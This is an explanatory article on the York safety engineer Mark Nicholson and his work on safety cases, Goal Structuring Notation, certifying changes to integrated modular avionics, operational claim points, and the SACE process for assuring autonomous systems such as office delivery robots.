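# Mark Nicholson on safety cases and the assurance of autonomous systems

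## Nicholson's career and the basics of a safety case

Mark Nicholson is a system safety engineer at the University of York in England. System safety engineers study how a complex system, such as an aircraft, a railway or a medical device, could hurt people, and how to reduce that risk. Nicholson studies how the builders of a computer-based system can show a regulator, or the people who will operate it, that it is safe enough to use. He has written on aircraft computers that several functions share, on the safety of data and, in recent years, on autonomous systems, which can make decisions without direct human control.

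According to the University of York's staff page *Dr Mark Nicholson*, before working in safety he took a first degree at York in economics and statistics and a master's at Southampton in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. His York doctorate was on allocating tasks in hard real-time systems, which means deciding which processor runs which task so that every task meets its deadline. In such a system a late answer counts as a failure even if it is correct, as when a flight computer works out the right position for a control surface too late. Nicholson was a research associate at York from 1991 to 1997, a research and teaching fellow from 1998, and a senior fellow from 2012, with work on master's programmes in automotive safety and, in China, railway safety. York's current staff list has him as a Reader, the grade just below professor. Nearly all his published work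 is joint. dblp's *Mark Nicholson 0001*, an incomplete bibliography, has nine entries from 1993 to 2024, and he wrote only one of them alone.

Nicholson was on the core team of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which ran at the University of York from 2018 to 2023. According to Tim Kelly's *Introduction to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity, contributed £10 million and the university about £2 million. Kelly listed several open problems, including how to assure a system's normal functions. Safety engineers had traditionally concentrated on what happens when a part fails, but a self-driving car can hit someone even when every part works, because its software misread the scene. The programme funded 26 demonstrator projects and trained more than 1,000 people, according to the university's *The Assuring Autonomy International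 Programme*. Early demonstrators included construction machinery in Sweden and a system for managing medication in a Derby intensive care unit. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a £10 million partnership between the foundation and the university, followed in 2024. Its director is John McDermid, who also heads York's safety research group.

### Teaching

Teaching has taken up a large share of Nicholson's working life, much of it inside companies. Between November 2012 and June 2013 he taught for five days at Airbus and sixteen at the defence company BAE. In July 2026 the University of York's *Safe AI and Autonomous Systems Training* page listed him as the contact for its AI courses. The strand for industry teaches companies how to build technical arguments and evidence about an AI system, and how to assure teams of people and machines. The strand for regulators and policy makers covers how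 to frame guidance and review proposals to bring AI into service. Past trainees have come from the National Health Service, the Health and Safety Executive and the Department for Transport. In November 2026 Nicholson gave the first talk, "AI Systems Safety Assurance Delta", at the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance for AI Systems*, a one-day meeting in London for engineers, managers and regulators.

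York also runs an MSc in Safety Critical Systems Engineering, led by Richard Hawkins, a frequent co-author of Nicholson's. Most of the students already work in industry, and applicants normally need two years of relevant experience. Engineers can take parts of the degree as short courses, with eight offered in 2026–27. The course on hazards teaches structured methods for identifying what could go wrong and how to rate each possibility by severity and probability. In *Safety Case Development and Review (SCDR)*, students write safety arguments and review other people's. *AI and Autonomous Systems Safety (AISS)* covers the basics of machine learning, the law and ethics of autonomous systems, how people work alongside them, and how to keep assuring a system after its release.

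Nicholson has argued that universities teach far too little about the safety of technologies such as robotics. For *Skills for Assuring the Safe Adoption of Emerging Technology*, a discussion paper that predates a robotics degree York planned for 2023, he and Osborne searched university prospectuses in the UK, Europe and North America. They found only two institutions, Hertfordshire and York, that taught the subject beyond an introductory level. That count deserves some caution, because they worked in the department that runs the York course and a prospectus gives only a limited picture of what a university teaches. Two other findings are stronger evidence. York could take only twenty postgraduates a year, and when the Assuring Autonomy programme asked its demonstrator projects every quarter what knowledge and skills their work required, most could not answer, even with help. Universities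 have little to base a syllabus on if the teams building these systems cannot list the skills they need.

### What a safety case is

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. For an insulin pump, delivering more insulin than the patient needs is a hazard because it could lead to coma or death. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Nobody can reduce the risk of a useful machine to zero, so British practice is to reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the point at which any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.

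A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. It consists of claims, which are statements that could be true or false ("the pump stops when its reservoir is empty"), and evidence for them, such as test results, analyses or maintenance records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. The use and environment matter because a pump that is safe on a ward full of nurses may be dangerous when used by a frightened parent at home.

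The safety case has its roots in the nuclear industry of the 1950s, according to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020). Engineers commonly trace it instead to the inquiry into Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where an explosion and fire killed 167 people in 1988, as Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024) do in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*. The inquiry, which Lord Cullen led, considered in 1990 how offshore operators could give argument and evidence for the safety of their operations. *Safety Cases* dates the theory to the 1990s, when Kelly and McDermid at York and Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield at the consultancy Adelard made the argument an explicit, central part of the case. Both groups drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal logic, and each produced a way of drawing arguments, which at York was Goal Structuring Notation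 (GSN).

### A small argument in GSN

GSN has four main elements, which an example from Fenn and colleagues, adapted from earlier work, illustrates. At the top is a **goal**, GSN's name for a claim, which here is that the insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use. Nobody could check this claim as it stands, because "adequately safe" and "routine use" are undefined. So the engineer attaches **context**. One element defines routine use for different types of patient in different settings, another defines "adequately safe", and another points to the pump's design documents.

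Below the goal is a **strategy**, which states how the argument will proceed. Here the strategy is to go through the credible hazards, and its context element lists them. The extract in the paper stops there, but a branch could continue down to the evidence. If an overdose is on the list, it gets its own goal, such as that the pump cannot exceed the maximum dose set for the patient. Below that goal is a **solution**, which in GSN means a reference to evidence, perhaps the report of tests in which engineers tried to force the pump past its limit. One kind of arrow runs from each claim to whatever supports it, and another runs from the claim to its context.

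The drawing helps a reviewer pinpoint where the reasoning is weak, though it adds no new evidence. For instance, the tests may have used only new pumps, or the hazard list may leave out the possibility of a child sitting on the controls.

### Nimrod and "paper safety"

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in the air over Helmand Province in Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009; reprinted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). Those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because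 it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a "tick-box" exercise.

Haddon-Cave (2017), by then a judge, went over the details of the safety case for nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the whole case to the aircraft's original manufacturers. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods at their home base took part, and very few there knew that the case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. The case left 40% of the risks open or without proper mitigation, including the fatal one.

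He found that military safety cases in general were so long that they buried the catastrophic hazards among trivial ones. Consultants wrote them in back offices, sometimes without ever having seen the type of aircraft. Auditors checked that the writers had followed the process, but not whether the argument was any good. Perhaps worst, the writers set out to argue that the aircraft was safe when they should have asked how it might be unsafe. Little of this was new, as witnesses had told Lord Cullen much the same at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a decade after Piper Alpha.

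Haddon-Cave also criticised GSN. He had seen drawings yards long, and he warned that an argument whose top goal is "the system is safe" can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He agreed with Kelly and McDermid, two of the people most responsible for the York approach, who held that a case should argue that the risks are controlled and should mark the areas where more work is needed. The pump example still has the older form, with "adequately safe" in its top goal. Its context elements reduce the temptation to work backwards from that conclusion, but they do not remove it.

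Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the safety case but reform it. He proposed renaming it the "Risk Case", bringing the work back in-house and giving operators and maintainers a major part in it. The Defence Standard of the time defined a safety case as a "compelling, comprehensive and valid case" that a system is safe. He would have accepted "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP", a more modest aim but one that is harder to meet with paperwork alone.

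Nobody has good evidence that safety cases work, though one badly made safety case does not show that the method fails. Habli and his co-authors, all at York, looked for research on whether safety cases are worth the effort and found very little. The main study drew on existing literature and interviews with practitioners about their own experience, and accounts of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". Habli and colleagues took seriously the objection that people who write a case for safety tend to notice whatever supports it. They also pointed out that most other safety activities lack this kind of evidence, so safety cases should be compared with the alternatives, such as detailed rules for each industry. That seems right, but the argument for using safety cases still rests mostly on plausibility.

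### Three arguments in place of one

One response to the Nimrod criticism was to restructure the argument. Older safety cases usually put everything into a single structure. Under the claim about overdoses, an engineer might list the test results, the qualifications of the testers, and the clauses of the standard that the tests satisfied. Only the test results bear directly on whether the pump can give an overdose. The qualifications affect how much to trust those results, and the clauses matter to an auditor. Mixing all three across hundreds of claims produces the kind of document that Haddon-Cave described.

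The Safety-Critical Systems Club's assurance case guidance of 2021 therefore divides the case into three, as Fenn and colleagues recount:

- The **risk argument** holds the claims and evidence about the risk itself. Everything in it must have a direct role in the chain of causes that leads to a hazard.
- The **confidence argument** gives the reasons for believing the risk argument. It may refer only to elements of that argument.
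- The **conformance argument** shows that the system meets a standard or regulation.

The risk argument and the confidence argument need a link, or the confidence argument will become general praise of the company's procedures. Hawkins, Kelly and two co-authors introduced that link, the assurance claim point (ACP), in 2011. An ACP is a small mark on the GSN drawing at a place where a reader might reasonably ask "why should I believe this?", and it refers to a separate argument that gives the reasons. In the pump example, one ACP sits on the list of credible hazards. The risk argument works through that list, so any hazard missing from the list is also missing from the rest of the argument. The confidence argument for this ACP has to show that the list is complete enough, for example by describing how the team searched for hazards and who took part. A reader who only wants to know how the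 designers prevent overdoses can skip it.

Fenn and her co-authors rightly call the split a partial response to the Nimrod Review. It addresses the length and confusion of safety cases, and makes it harder to pass off compliance with a standard as a reduction in risk. It would not have stopped the Ministry from outsourcing the Nimrod case, or the people who wrote it from assuming from the start that the aircraft was safe. It also does not involve the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, whose absence Haddon-Cave thought so damaging. To include them, Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson proposed a second kind of mark, the operational claim point, for places where a design argument depends on how people use or maintain the system.

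## Keeping a safety argument valid when a system changes or enters service

An airliner stays in service for 20 to 30 years. In that time its owners replace processors, rewrite software and add functions, and the people who fly and maintain it change. Any of this can invalidate a safety case that was correct when the aircraft entered service. Nicholson and his co-authors addressed changes to aircraft computers in a group of papers from 2000 to 2005, and the move from design into everyday use in the operational claim point papers of 2024 and 2025.

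### Why shared computers broke the old practice

Airliners of the 1990s had a separate computer for each major function. This federated design let certification authorities assess each computer largely on its own, but it was expensive to change. The software depended so closely on its hardware that adding a small feature or replacing a discontinued processor could mean reworking much of the safety case. Even when manufacturers saved their changes for one big mid-life update, they had often lost track of the reasons behind the original design, so they wrote a new safety case instead of repairing the old one.

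Integrated modular avionics (IMA) runs several functions on one processor, using software partitions instead of separate boxes. Each partition has its own area of memory and its own slot in a repeating schedule, so an application stuck in an infinite loop should waste only its own slot. Applications reach the hardware only through an operating system, using a fixed set of calls known as the application programming interface (API).

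In *Generating and Maintaining a Safety Argument for Integrated Modular Systems*, presented at an Australian workshop in November 2000, Nicholson, Conmy and colleagues examined how such systems affect certification. They preferred the wider term "integrated modular systems" because they thought their points also applied outside aviation. When functions share a processor, physical separation can no longer be used as proof that one cannot disturb another. A fault in the units that manage the sharing can affect several functions at once. Unless the certification authority accepts existing evidence for the unchanged parts, every small upgrade requires recertifying the whole system, at a prohibitive cost.

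The civil standards of the time still assumed one system at a time, and the British and American military standards did not cover the subject. Even the basic design was so unsettled that the top question at a recent workshop had been what an integrated modular system was. The four authors therefore built their method on one published design standard, ARINC 653. They aimed for incremental certification, which means approving a change without reapproving the whole system.

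### Tracing the effects of a change

Long before any change, the designers write one argument for the platform (the processors, the operating system and their supporting equipment) and separate arguments for the applications. A bug fix in the operating system may then require no change to the applications' arguments, and a new version of an application that obeys the API rules requires no change to the platform's argument. But if a platform failure can spread into the applications, separate arguments only hide the connection. Nicholson and colleagues therefore required the split in the design as well as in the documents.

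When someone proposes a change, the engineers place it in one of eight categories:

1. A change to an application, with effects that stay inside one partition.
2. A change to an application, with effects that cross partition boundaries.
3. A new application, with effects that stay inside one partition.
4. A new application, with effects that cross partition boundaries.
5. A new or modified application that requires the engineers to move the partition boundaries.
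6. A change to the hardware.
7. A change to the way the API works internally.
8. A change to the operating system.

A change's effects stay inside a partition if nothing outside it depends on a function or resource that the change alters. Keeping the old approval generally takes more work for changes further down the list.

Each category would have a roadmap, meaning a set of steps and evidence that the certification authority has accepted in advance. For a modified application, the engineers would check that the old assumptions still hold, load the new software by a process that cannot create a hazard, and update the master record of what is installed where. They would also test that the supposedly unaffected applications are unaffected, and show that the pilots understand anything that now behaves differently. For some categories, the roadmap would be full recertification.

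The engineers then trace the effects from the changed partition to other partitions, other computing modules and finally other cabinets of modules. Some effects damage the safety argument directly, for example when old test results no longer apply to the software on board. Others undermine an assumption, such as the shared infrastructure having less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing. The engineers stop when the effects can spread no further or all remaining effects are benign.

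The effect of a change is benign if the new safety argument is "logically equivalent" to the old one. The evidence may differ, but it must show that the modified system has acceptably similar safety properties. The authority effectively approves a family of systems, and engineers can switch between them without new approval. "Logically equivalent" sounds more precise than it is, because someone still has to decide what counts as acceptably similar.

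### A timing example

Timing is the easiest property to judge, because a function either meets its deadline or misses it. Suppose function A on one processor calculates a value and sends it to function B on another. In this invented example, B starts at a fixed offset of 10 milliseconds (ms) into each cycle, and A's worst-case response time, the longest it can take to deliver its result, is 8 ms. The message always arrives at least 2 ms before B starts.

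A new version of A takes up to 9.5 ms. B still starts at 10 ms with fresh data, so the second processor's schedule is unchanged and needs no new analysis. The engineers must still re-analyse the first processor, because a slower A could delay other functions there. If those functions still meet their deadlines, the timing claims hold, supported by new evidence, and the new argument is logically equivalent to the old one.

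Now suppose A takes up to 11 ms. B could start a millisecond before its message arrives and work from an old value. The engineers have to repeat the timing analysis for the whole system.

The technique comes from earlier work by Iain Bate, one of the four authors. Under a previous scheme by Sun and Liu, B would start as soon as A's worst case had passed, at 8 ms, but any growth in A would shift B's start and force a new analysis of the second processor. In Bate's version, B waits 2 ms longer in every cycle, which gives A some room to grow without shifting B's start. Nicholson and colleagues wanted slack of this kind in the memory partitions too, so how easily an aircraft can be changed in its fifteenth year depends partly on how much spare capacity its designers allowed at the start.

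When the paper was written, no authority had accepted a roadmap for any of the eight categories, and the authors had not settled which categories could be handled incrementally and which needed recertification. They set aside the contractual question of who keeps the evidence up to date, although they thought the scheme would fail without an answer. Their timing argument did not cover how quickly the system detects a failure. The top goal of their overall argument was "IMS is acceptably safe", a form that Haddon-Cave later warned against. The work was a worked example and did not involve a real aircraft or a real certification.

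### Contracts and reconfiguration

The effects of a change are much easier to trace if somebody has already written down what depends on what. In *Safety Assurance Contracts for Integrated Modular Avionics*, written for a 2003 workshop, Conmy, Nicholson and McDermid (2004) proposed recording these dependencies as contracts between components. They analysed each component within the whole design to find its safety requirements, then recorded what it guarantees to any component that relies on it. In an invented example, a braking application might rely on the operating system to deliver wheel-speed readings within 5 ms. Programmers could then rewrite the operating system without re-examining the safety argument for braking, as long as the new version met the 5 ms limit and the contract's other terms. However, a contract covers only the dependencies that someone noticed.

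An IMA system can also change itself by moving to another arrangement of its software if a processor fails in flight. The 2000 paper relied on a look-up table of valid configurations, which engineers would have shown to be safe beforehand. The platform and every application would have to meet their timing requirements in each chosen configuration, including those with only the minimum capacity needed to operate.

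Jolliffe (2005), in *Producing a safety case for IMA blueprints*, treated such a table as the first of three steps, followed by reconfiguring the system on the ground between flights and then reconfiguring it dynamically. A blueprint is a stored description of how the software maps onto the hardware. Each step is harder to argue for than the one before, because engineers can check every row of a short table but not every arrangement that a system might generate. Jolliffe, who worked at the defence company QinetiQ, was not certain that the analysis techniques of the day could support a satisfactory argument. He and Nicholson also wrote a joint paper that year on a preliminary safety case for blueprints. Nicholson's one solo paper in the dblp list, also from 2005, is about health monitoring for reconfigurable control systems. Health monitoring means watching a system for faults, which is necessary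 to determine when to use the table.

Montano's York doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Reconfiguration of Safety-Critical Systems* (2011), found safety problems in fully automatic reconfiguration, which tends to hide the change from the pilots who have to cope with it. Montano built a system that gave pilots the reasons for each option, its consequences and the uncertainty in the sensor readings. In seven experiments with thirteen civilian pilots, the system improved their decisions and reduced their workload under heavy time pressure. The group was small, but the finding supports the inclusion of pilots' understanding in the 2000 roadmap.

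### How operational claim points work

Even when a system is designed correctly, its safety can depend on how a mechanic maintains it years later. Safety cases often cover this with a loose reference to "standard operating procedures". An operational claim point (OCP) replaces that reference with a specific claim, which the operator supports in a separate operational argument.

Fenn and colleagues expected engineers to use OCPs mostly on context, such as a temperature limit that operators have to respect throughout the system's life, and on evidence, such as a record of staff competence that goes out of date when experienced people leave. The insulin pump's hazard list, which already has an assurance claim point, also needs an OCP because the operator has to spot any new hazards that appear in use.

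Airliner doors are a good example. If the crew open a door in an emergency, an evacuation chute must deploy automatically. After a normal flight the chute must not deploy, so the crew switch the doors to manual before opening them. Design evidence can show that the chute deploys, but not that mechanics will still be servicing it in ten years or that the crew will remember to switch the doors to manual. Fenn and colleagues put one OCP on the chute's design and another on the switching procedure. The airline addresses the first with its servicing schedule, independent approval of any work on the chutes, and a review of the maintenance logs before each flight. It addresses the second with crew training, rehearsals in simulated conditions, and an independent check on every flight.

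Designers also benefit, because the OCPs show them how much they are asking of other people, and they may decide to design a problem out instead. Fenn and colleagues still need a way to check a whole set of OCPs for overlap and shared weaknesses. For example, six claims that all rely on one overworked inspector's signature are weaker than they look.

### The collider's beam-dump block

The first OCP paper used small examples that its authors had drawn up or adapted. *Practical Examples of a New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Cases* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2025) uses a larger one, a safety case that other researchers had written and checked with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The safety case covers the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre particle accelerator, from damage. When conditions become dangerous, this system diverts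 the beam out of the ring into a block that absorbs its energy. The block must not overheat, so the operators have to limit how many experiments they run and how often.

The published case contains signs that CERN once controlled the temperature by making operators wait between experiments, and later automated the control. Fenn and colleagues invented three scenarios around this possibility. They did not see CERN's procedures and do not suggest that any of these events happened there.

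In the first scenario, the control is a minimum waiting time that the operators enforce themselves. They helped work out how the collider would run, they know what an overheated block would mean, and nobody is pressing them to hurry. The OCP is on this manual procedure, and the operational argument has to show, among other things, that the operators are adequately trained in it.

In the second scenario, the collider is in regular service, and monitoring shows that experiments increasingly start before the block is cool enough. The original operators may have been replaced by people who know less about the danger, or a long run without trouble may have made experienced staff careless. There may also be commercial pressure to run more experiments. More training might help with some of this, but not if the designers miscalculated how fast the block cools, because operators who followed the rule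 exactly would still start too early. The engineers therefore measure the block's temperature directly instead of inferring it from elapsed time, and the control system prevents a new experiment until the block has cooled. Because this changes the design of a working system, they also need to trace its effects on the rest of the safety case.

Fenn and colleagues then drop the OCP, since the operator no longer controls anything, and support the new design with an assurance claim point. Dropping the OCP seems premature. A temperature sensor can drift or fail, so the system now depends on the maintenance crew instead of the control room operator. Elsewhere in the paper, they put an OCP on the maintenance of the equipment that monitors the power supply to the beam-diverting magnets, and the temperature sensor needs one for the same reason.

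The third scenario combines the two controls. Someone has to decide in advance which control takes priority if the sensor shows a cool block before the minimum time has passed. Waiting until both controls allow a start may be safer, but operators would need training to wait when only one does. There is only one Large Hadron Collider, but many organisations may operate the same type of aircraft, each with its own procedures. One design safety case may then need several operational ones.

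The scenarios show that engineers can use OCPs to record a change of control during a system's life. The researchers wrote the operators' side themselves, so the scenarios do not show whether operators would find the resulting arguments useful.

### The case for bow-ties

Some safety engineers would give operators a different tool, the bow-tie diagram. It has an unwanted event in the middle, such as the block overheating, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers sit on the lines connecting these to the event, such as a waiting time on the left and an emergency shutdown on the right. An operator can understand the diagram quickly and check that each barrier is in place.

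Acfield and Weaver (2012), in *Integrating Safety Management through the Bowtie Concept*, called on the industry to shift its focus from traditional safety cases to bow-ties. An organisation could use the same model to manage risks, plan changes, investigate incidents and work with other organisations. Fenn and colleagues take them to mean that a safety case is the wrong basis for decisions in operation. They also quote research by Hayes that gives this objection some support. Hayes found that operational managers rarely think in terms of risk, and concentrate on following rules and keeping barriers sound.

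Fenn and colleagues agree that design arguments are often too complicated for operators, but they would rather show operators a smaller part of the argument than replace it. They argue that people using barriers can lose sight of how each one reduces the risk and how far to trust it. Someone who sees only "minimum wait between experiments" on a diagram cannot tell whether a shorter wait would be safe after a short experiment. Checking the barriers can then become a compliance exercise, which was one of Haddon-Cave's complaints about safety cases.

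They are right about what a bare bow-tie leaves out, but an OCP may not solve the problem. The operational argument for the aircraft doors consists largely of schedules, training and checks, which a busy airline could tick off as mechanically as it ticks off barriers. Only a trial with operators could settle this. Fenn and colleagues listed one as future work in 2024, but the 2025 paper does not report one, and there seems to have been no follow-up since.

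The two tools can also work together. Acfield and Weaver built a safety argument for managing change around a bow-tie. Piper Alpha made safety cases prominent in the offshore industry, and *Safety Case Management in the United Kingdom Offshore Industry* (Stanley, 2026) discusses "predictive bow ties" as part of managing the safety case.

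## Building a safety case for an autonomous system

Airlines rely on crews and mechanics to notice when something unusual happens, but an autonomous system often has to handle such events without human help. London's Docklands Light Railway has used this kind of automation with a good safety record, according to *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024), but barriers keep people off its tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic. Self-driving cars and robots that share a workplace with people operate in far less controlled surroundings.

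*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins et al., 2026) sets out a process for building a safety case for an autonomous system. Nicholson wrote it with Hawkins, Alexander, Osborne, Parsons, McDermid and Habli. They published the first version in July 2022 and version 1.1 in July 2026. Engineers follow SACE alongside their ordinary safety process, from the first concept down to the requirements for subsystems. A companion York guide, AMLAS, covers components that use machine learning.

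### The top claim

The argument starts with the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, then divides it into two narrower claims. The first is that the system is safe inside its defined operating context, meaning the tasks and conditions its designers planned for. The second is that it remains safe outside that context, where it may end up by accident or under a human operator's control.

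Within the operating context, the engineers identify the scenarios that could lead to harm, specify behaviour that would make each acceptably safe, and show that the design behaves that way. Assurance claim points mark the operating context, the list of scenarios and the specification.

The top claim has the form that Haddon-Cave warned against, and Hawkins and colleagues also keep the Defence Standard's word "compelling" in their definition of a safety case. The branch about operation outside the context partly corrects this, because engineers must plan for their own assumptions failing.

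The process has eight stages. Each ends with the engineers filling in a ready-made GSN argument, or pattern, with their own claims and evidence.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | A description of what the system is for | Its autonomous capabilities, a model of its operating conditions, and typical scenarios |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | The model and scenarios from stage 1 | An analysis of the system's decisions and a list of hazardous scenarios |
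| 3. Safe operating concept | The operating context, the hazardous scenarios and a definition of "sufficiently safe" | Safety requirements for the whole system and any restrictions on its use |
| 4. Safety requirements | Requirements from the level above and the proposed design | Requirements for each part of the system |
| 5. Design | Those requirements and a documented design process | A design, the reasons for it and an independent review |
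| 6. Hazardous failures | The design and the model of operating conditions | A safety analysis, with design changes, new requirements or new restrictions |
| 7. Operation outside the context | The model, the conditions expected beyond it, and the risks that stakeholders accept | A strategy for minimising risk, with evidence that it works |
| 8. Verification | The operating context and all the safety requirements | A test strategy, plan, log and results |

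Engineers repeat stages 4 to 6 at each level of the design, and a discovery at any stage can send them back to an earlier one.

### Describing where a robot will work

One example in the guidance is a robot that delivers small packages around an office. Hawkins and colleagues use it in only some stages, so some details below are invented to fill the gaps and are labelled as invented.

In stage 1, the engineers first define what the robot does by itself. It travels autonomously, but a person loads and unloads the packages. The engineers then write the operational domain model (ODM), which describes the conditions under which they will argue that the robot is safe. The car industry usually calls this the operational design domain.

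The hard part is choosing the level of detail. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may not detect translucent walls or doors, so the engineers need to record in the ODM what these are made of. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, they need to list children and adults separately. But every distinction multiplies the number of combinations to analyse. A hypothetical ODM with five wall materials, four floor surfaces, three lighting levels and six kinds of passer-by has 360 combinations.

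The engineers also describe operating scenarios, which are sequences of events inside the ODM. In one, the robot and a member of staff approach a right-angled corner of a corridor from opposite directions. No team can list every scenario in a busy environment, so some scenarios inside the ODM will go unassessed. Engineers can reduce the number of these by having experienced people review the scenarios, running simulations, and comparing the list with records from systems already in use. But they cannot show that none remain, so the pattern's claim that the scenarios are "completely and correctly identified" is very hard to support.

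### Hazardous scenarios

In Stage 2, the engineers break each operating scenario into steps. At some steps the robot needs information, such as whether an obstacle is in its path, and at others it has to choose what to do. For each choice, the engineers compare the real state of the world with the robot's "belief state", its internal record of that world, and work out what would follow from each option.

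For an object on the robot's path, Hawkins and colleagues reach these outcomes:

| Robot's choice | Robot has detected the object | Robot has not detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at the same speed | Collision | Collision |
| Continue more slowly | Less severe collision | Less severe collision |
| Change path to avoid the object | Safe | Not possible |
| Stop and wait | Possible obstruction | Possible obstruction |

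A hazardous scenario combines the operating scenario, the state of the environment and the decision. Here, the robot is following its planned path, a static object is in the way, and the robot keeps its speed and direction. The scenario leaves out the belief state because that is only a possible cause. The table supports this choice, since a robot that hits someone does the same damage whether its sensors missed the person or its software chose badly. Engineers still need to know the cause to fix the problem, but they can write the requirement without knowing it.

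Mistaken detections can be dangerous too. A car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who is not there could be hit from behind. The engineers can also rate how severe each outcome would be. The robot might bruise an adult but break a small child's bones, and a wet floor could make the impact worse by reducing the robot's braking.

An independent expert can review the list, or the team can run simulations to look for situations that the first analysis missed. The company's existing safety process still covers ordinary hazards, such as an electrical fault in the battery charger.

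### The safe operating concept

Stage 3 turns the hazardous scenarios into a safe operating concept, which specifies how the whole system must behave. Its requirements describe only what an outside observer could see. For instance, a car must keep enough distance to stop if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. Requirements for the brakes come later.

Hawkins and colleagues recommend a fixed sentence structure to keep the requirements clear. In one of their examples, a moving robot must sound a warning when a person is present. Even this clear sentence is ambiguous at the corridor corner, where someone can be present in the building but invisible to the robot. If "present" means "detected", the warning may come too late. The guidance suggests defining such terms in a project dictionary. An extra requirement, invented for this example, that the robot slow down before every blind corner would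 avoid relying on detection.

The concept may also include a reduced operating domain, a smaller set of conditions that applies when something has gone wrong. If a passenger shuttle loses its long-range sensors, it can continue to a safe place at low speed using its short-range ones. Designers can also keep the same domain but reduce what the system does. A car entering emergency roadworks could slow down and stay fully autonomous, keep its speed but hand everything except lane-keeping to the driver, or slow down and hand over those tasks.

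### From requirements to a design

In stage 4, the engineers divide each requirement among the parts of the system without losing its purpose. As an invented example, suppose the robot must stop before hitting a stationary person. It travels at 1 metre per second, takes half a second to react and then slows by 1 metre per second every second. It covers 0.5 metres while reacting and another 0.5 metres while braking, so its sensors must detect the person at least 1 metre away. On a wet floor that halves its braking rate, it needs 1.5 metres. A sensor requirement based on the dry floor would look reasonable, but the robot could still hit the person on a wet one.

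Stage 5 produces a design that can meet these requirements. Hawkins and colleagues want designers to consider three kinds of protection: robustness against surprises in the environment, tolerance of faults in the system, and a monitor that checks behaviour during operation. Robustness usually comes from redundancy, but identical components share weaknesses. Two lidars of the same model would probably both miss the translucent wall. A reviewer who did not work on the design then checks it for errors. For a high-risk system, the reviewer may need to come from another organisation.

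A design that meets every requirement may still do something dangerous that nobody thought to forbid, so in stage 6 the engineers look for hazardous failures in the design itself. In one method, HAZOP, they use guidewords to prompt questions about each part of the design. For object detection, "less" could mean that the robot detects fewer objects than are there, and "part of" that it detects only a piece of one. Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible", the latter because a plausible wrong answer is harder to catch than an absurd one. In their example, the engineers find that the robot may miss translucent walls, so they add a different type of sensor. They then have to analyse the changed design, because the new sensor could introduce new failures.

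### Leaving the operating domain

An autonomous system can leave its ODM without warning, as when a flash flood covers the road in front of a car, or gradually. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow, and cannot tell when sleet has become snow. Stage 7 covers what happens once the system is outside its ODM, starting with the hazards that the engineers expect there, though they can analyse only the conditions they think of.

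They then show that the system can recognise the boundary, usually by leaving a margin. A drone that can fly safely in winds below 15 kilometres per hour, with gusts up to 20, might use 12 as its limit. A car that can't measure heavy rain directly might use the point at which its wipers switch to their fastest setting. If conditions hover around the limit, the system may switch rapidly between "inside" and "outside", so it may be safer to make it stay "outside" for a minimum time.

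Narrowing the ODM does not always help, as the office robot shows. If its designers excluded translucent walls from the ODM instead of adding a sensor, the robot, with only lidar, could approach such a wall without any sign that it had left the domain. It would need another way to detect the boundary, such as a map of the corridors it may enter, and someone would have to keep the map current.

The next step is to consider transitions between four possible states, since the system may be inside or outside the ODM and under autonomous or human control. Leaving the ODM under autonomous control increases the risk. Switching from human control to autonomy while outside the ODM should never happen, and would indicate an error in the system. Handing control to a person should be safe if it succeeds in time, but that is difficult. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around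 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels more than 900 metres in that time. People are also bad at monitoring a machine when they rarely have to intervene, and they lose the skills they need for the difficult situations in which they do.

The engineers finally choose a minimum risk strategy, which defines how the system should behave outside the ODM. A submersible that has sunk too deep can return to its ODM by rising, but a car cannot change the weather that has taken it outside its own. Stopping can be hazardous for an office robot, because the table of outcomes lists obstruction as a possible hazard. In a hypothetical evacuation, a robot whose strategy was to stop would endanger people if it stopped in a fire exit. The strategy also depends on which risks different stakeholders accept. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that the engineers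 who judge a car's risk acceptable are usually not the passengers and other road users who bear it.

### Verification and the 2026 changes

In stage 8, the engineers gather evidence that the system meets its safety requirements. They can test the real robot in an office, but not in every combination of conditions. Simulation allows many more tests, including dangerous ones, if the engineers can show that it resembles the office closely enough. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a model of the system always has a stated property. The proof covers every case in the model, but not anything the model leaves out, such as a wall. Hawkins and colleagues advise using formal verification with caution and alongside testing.

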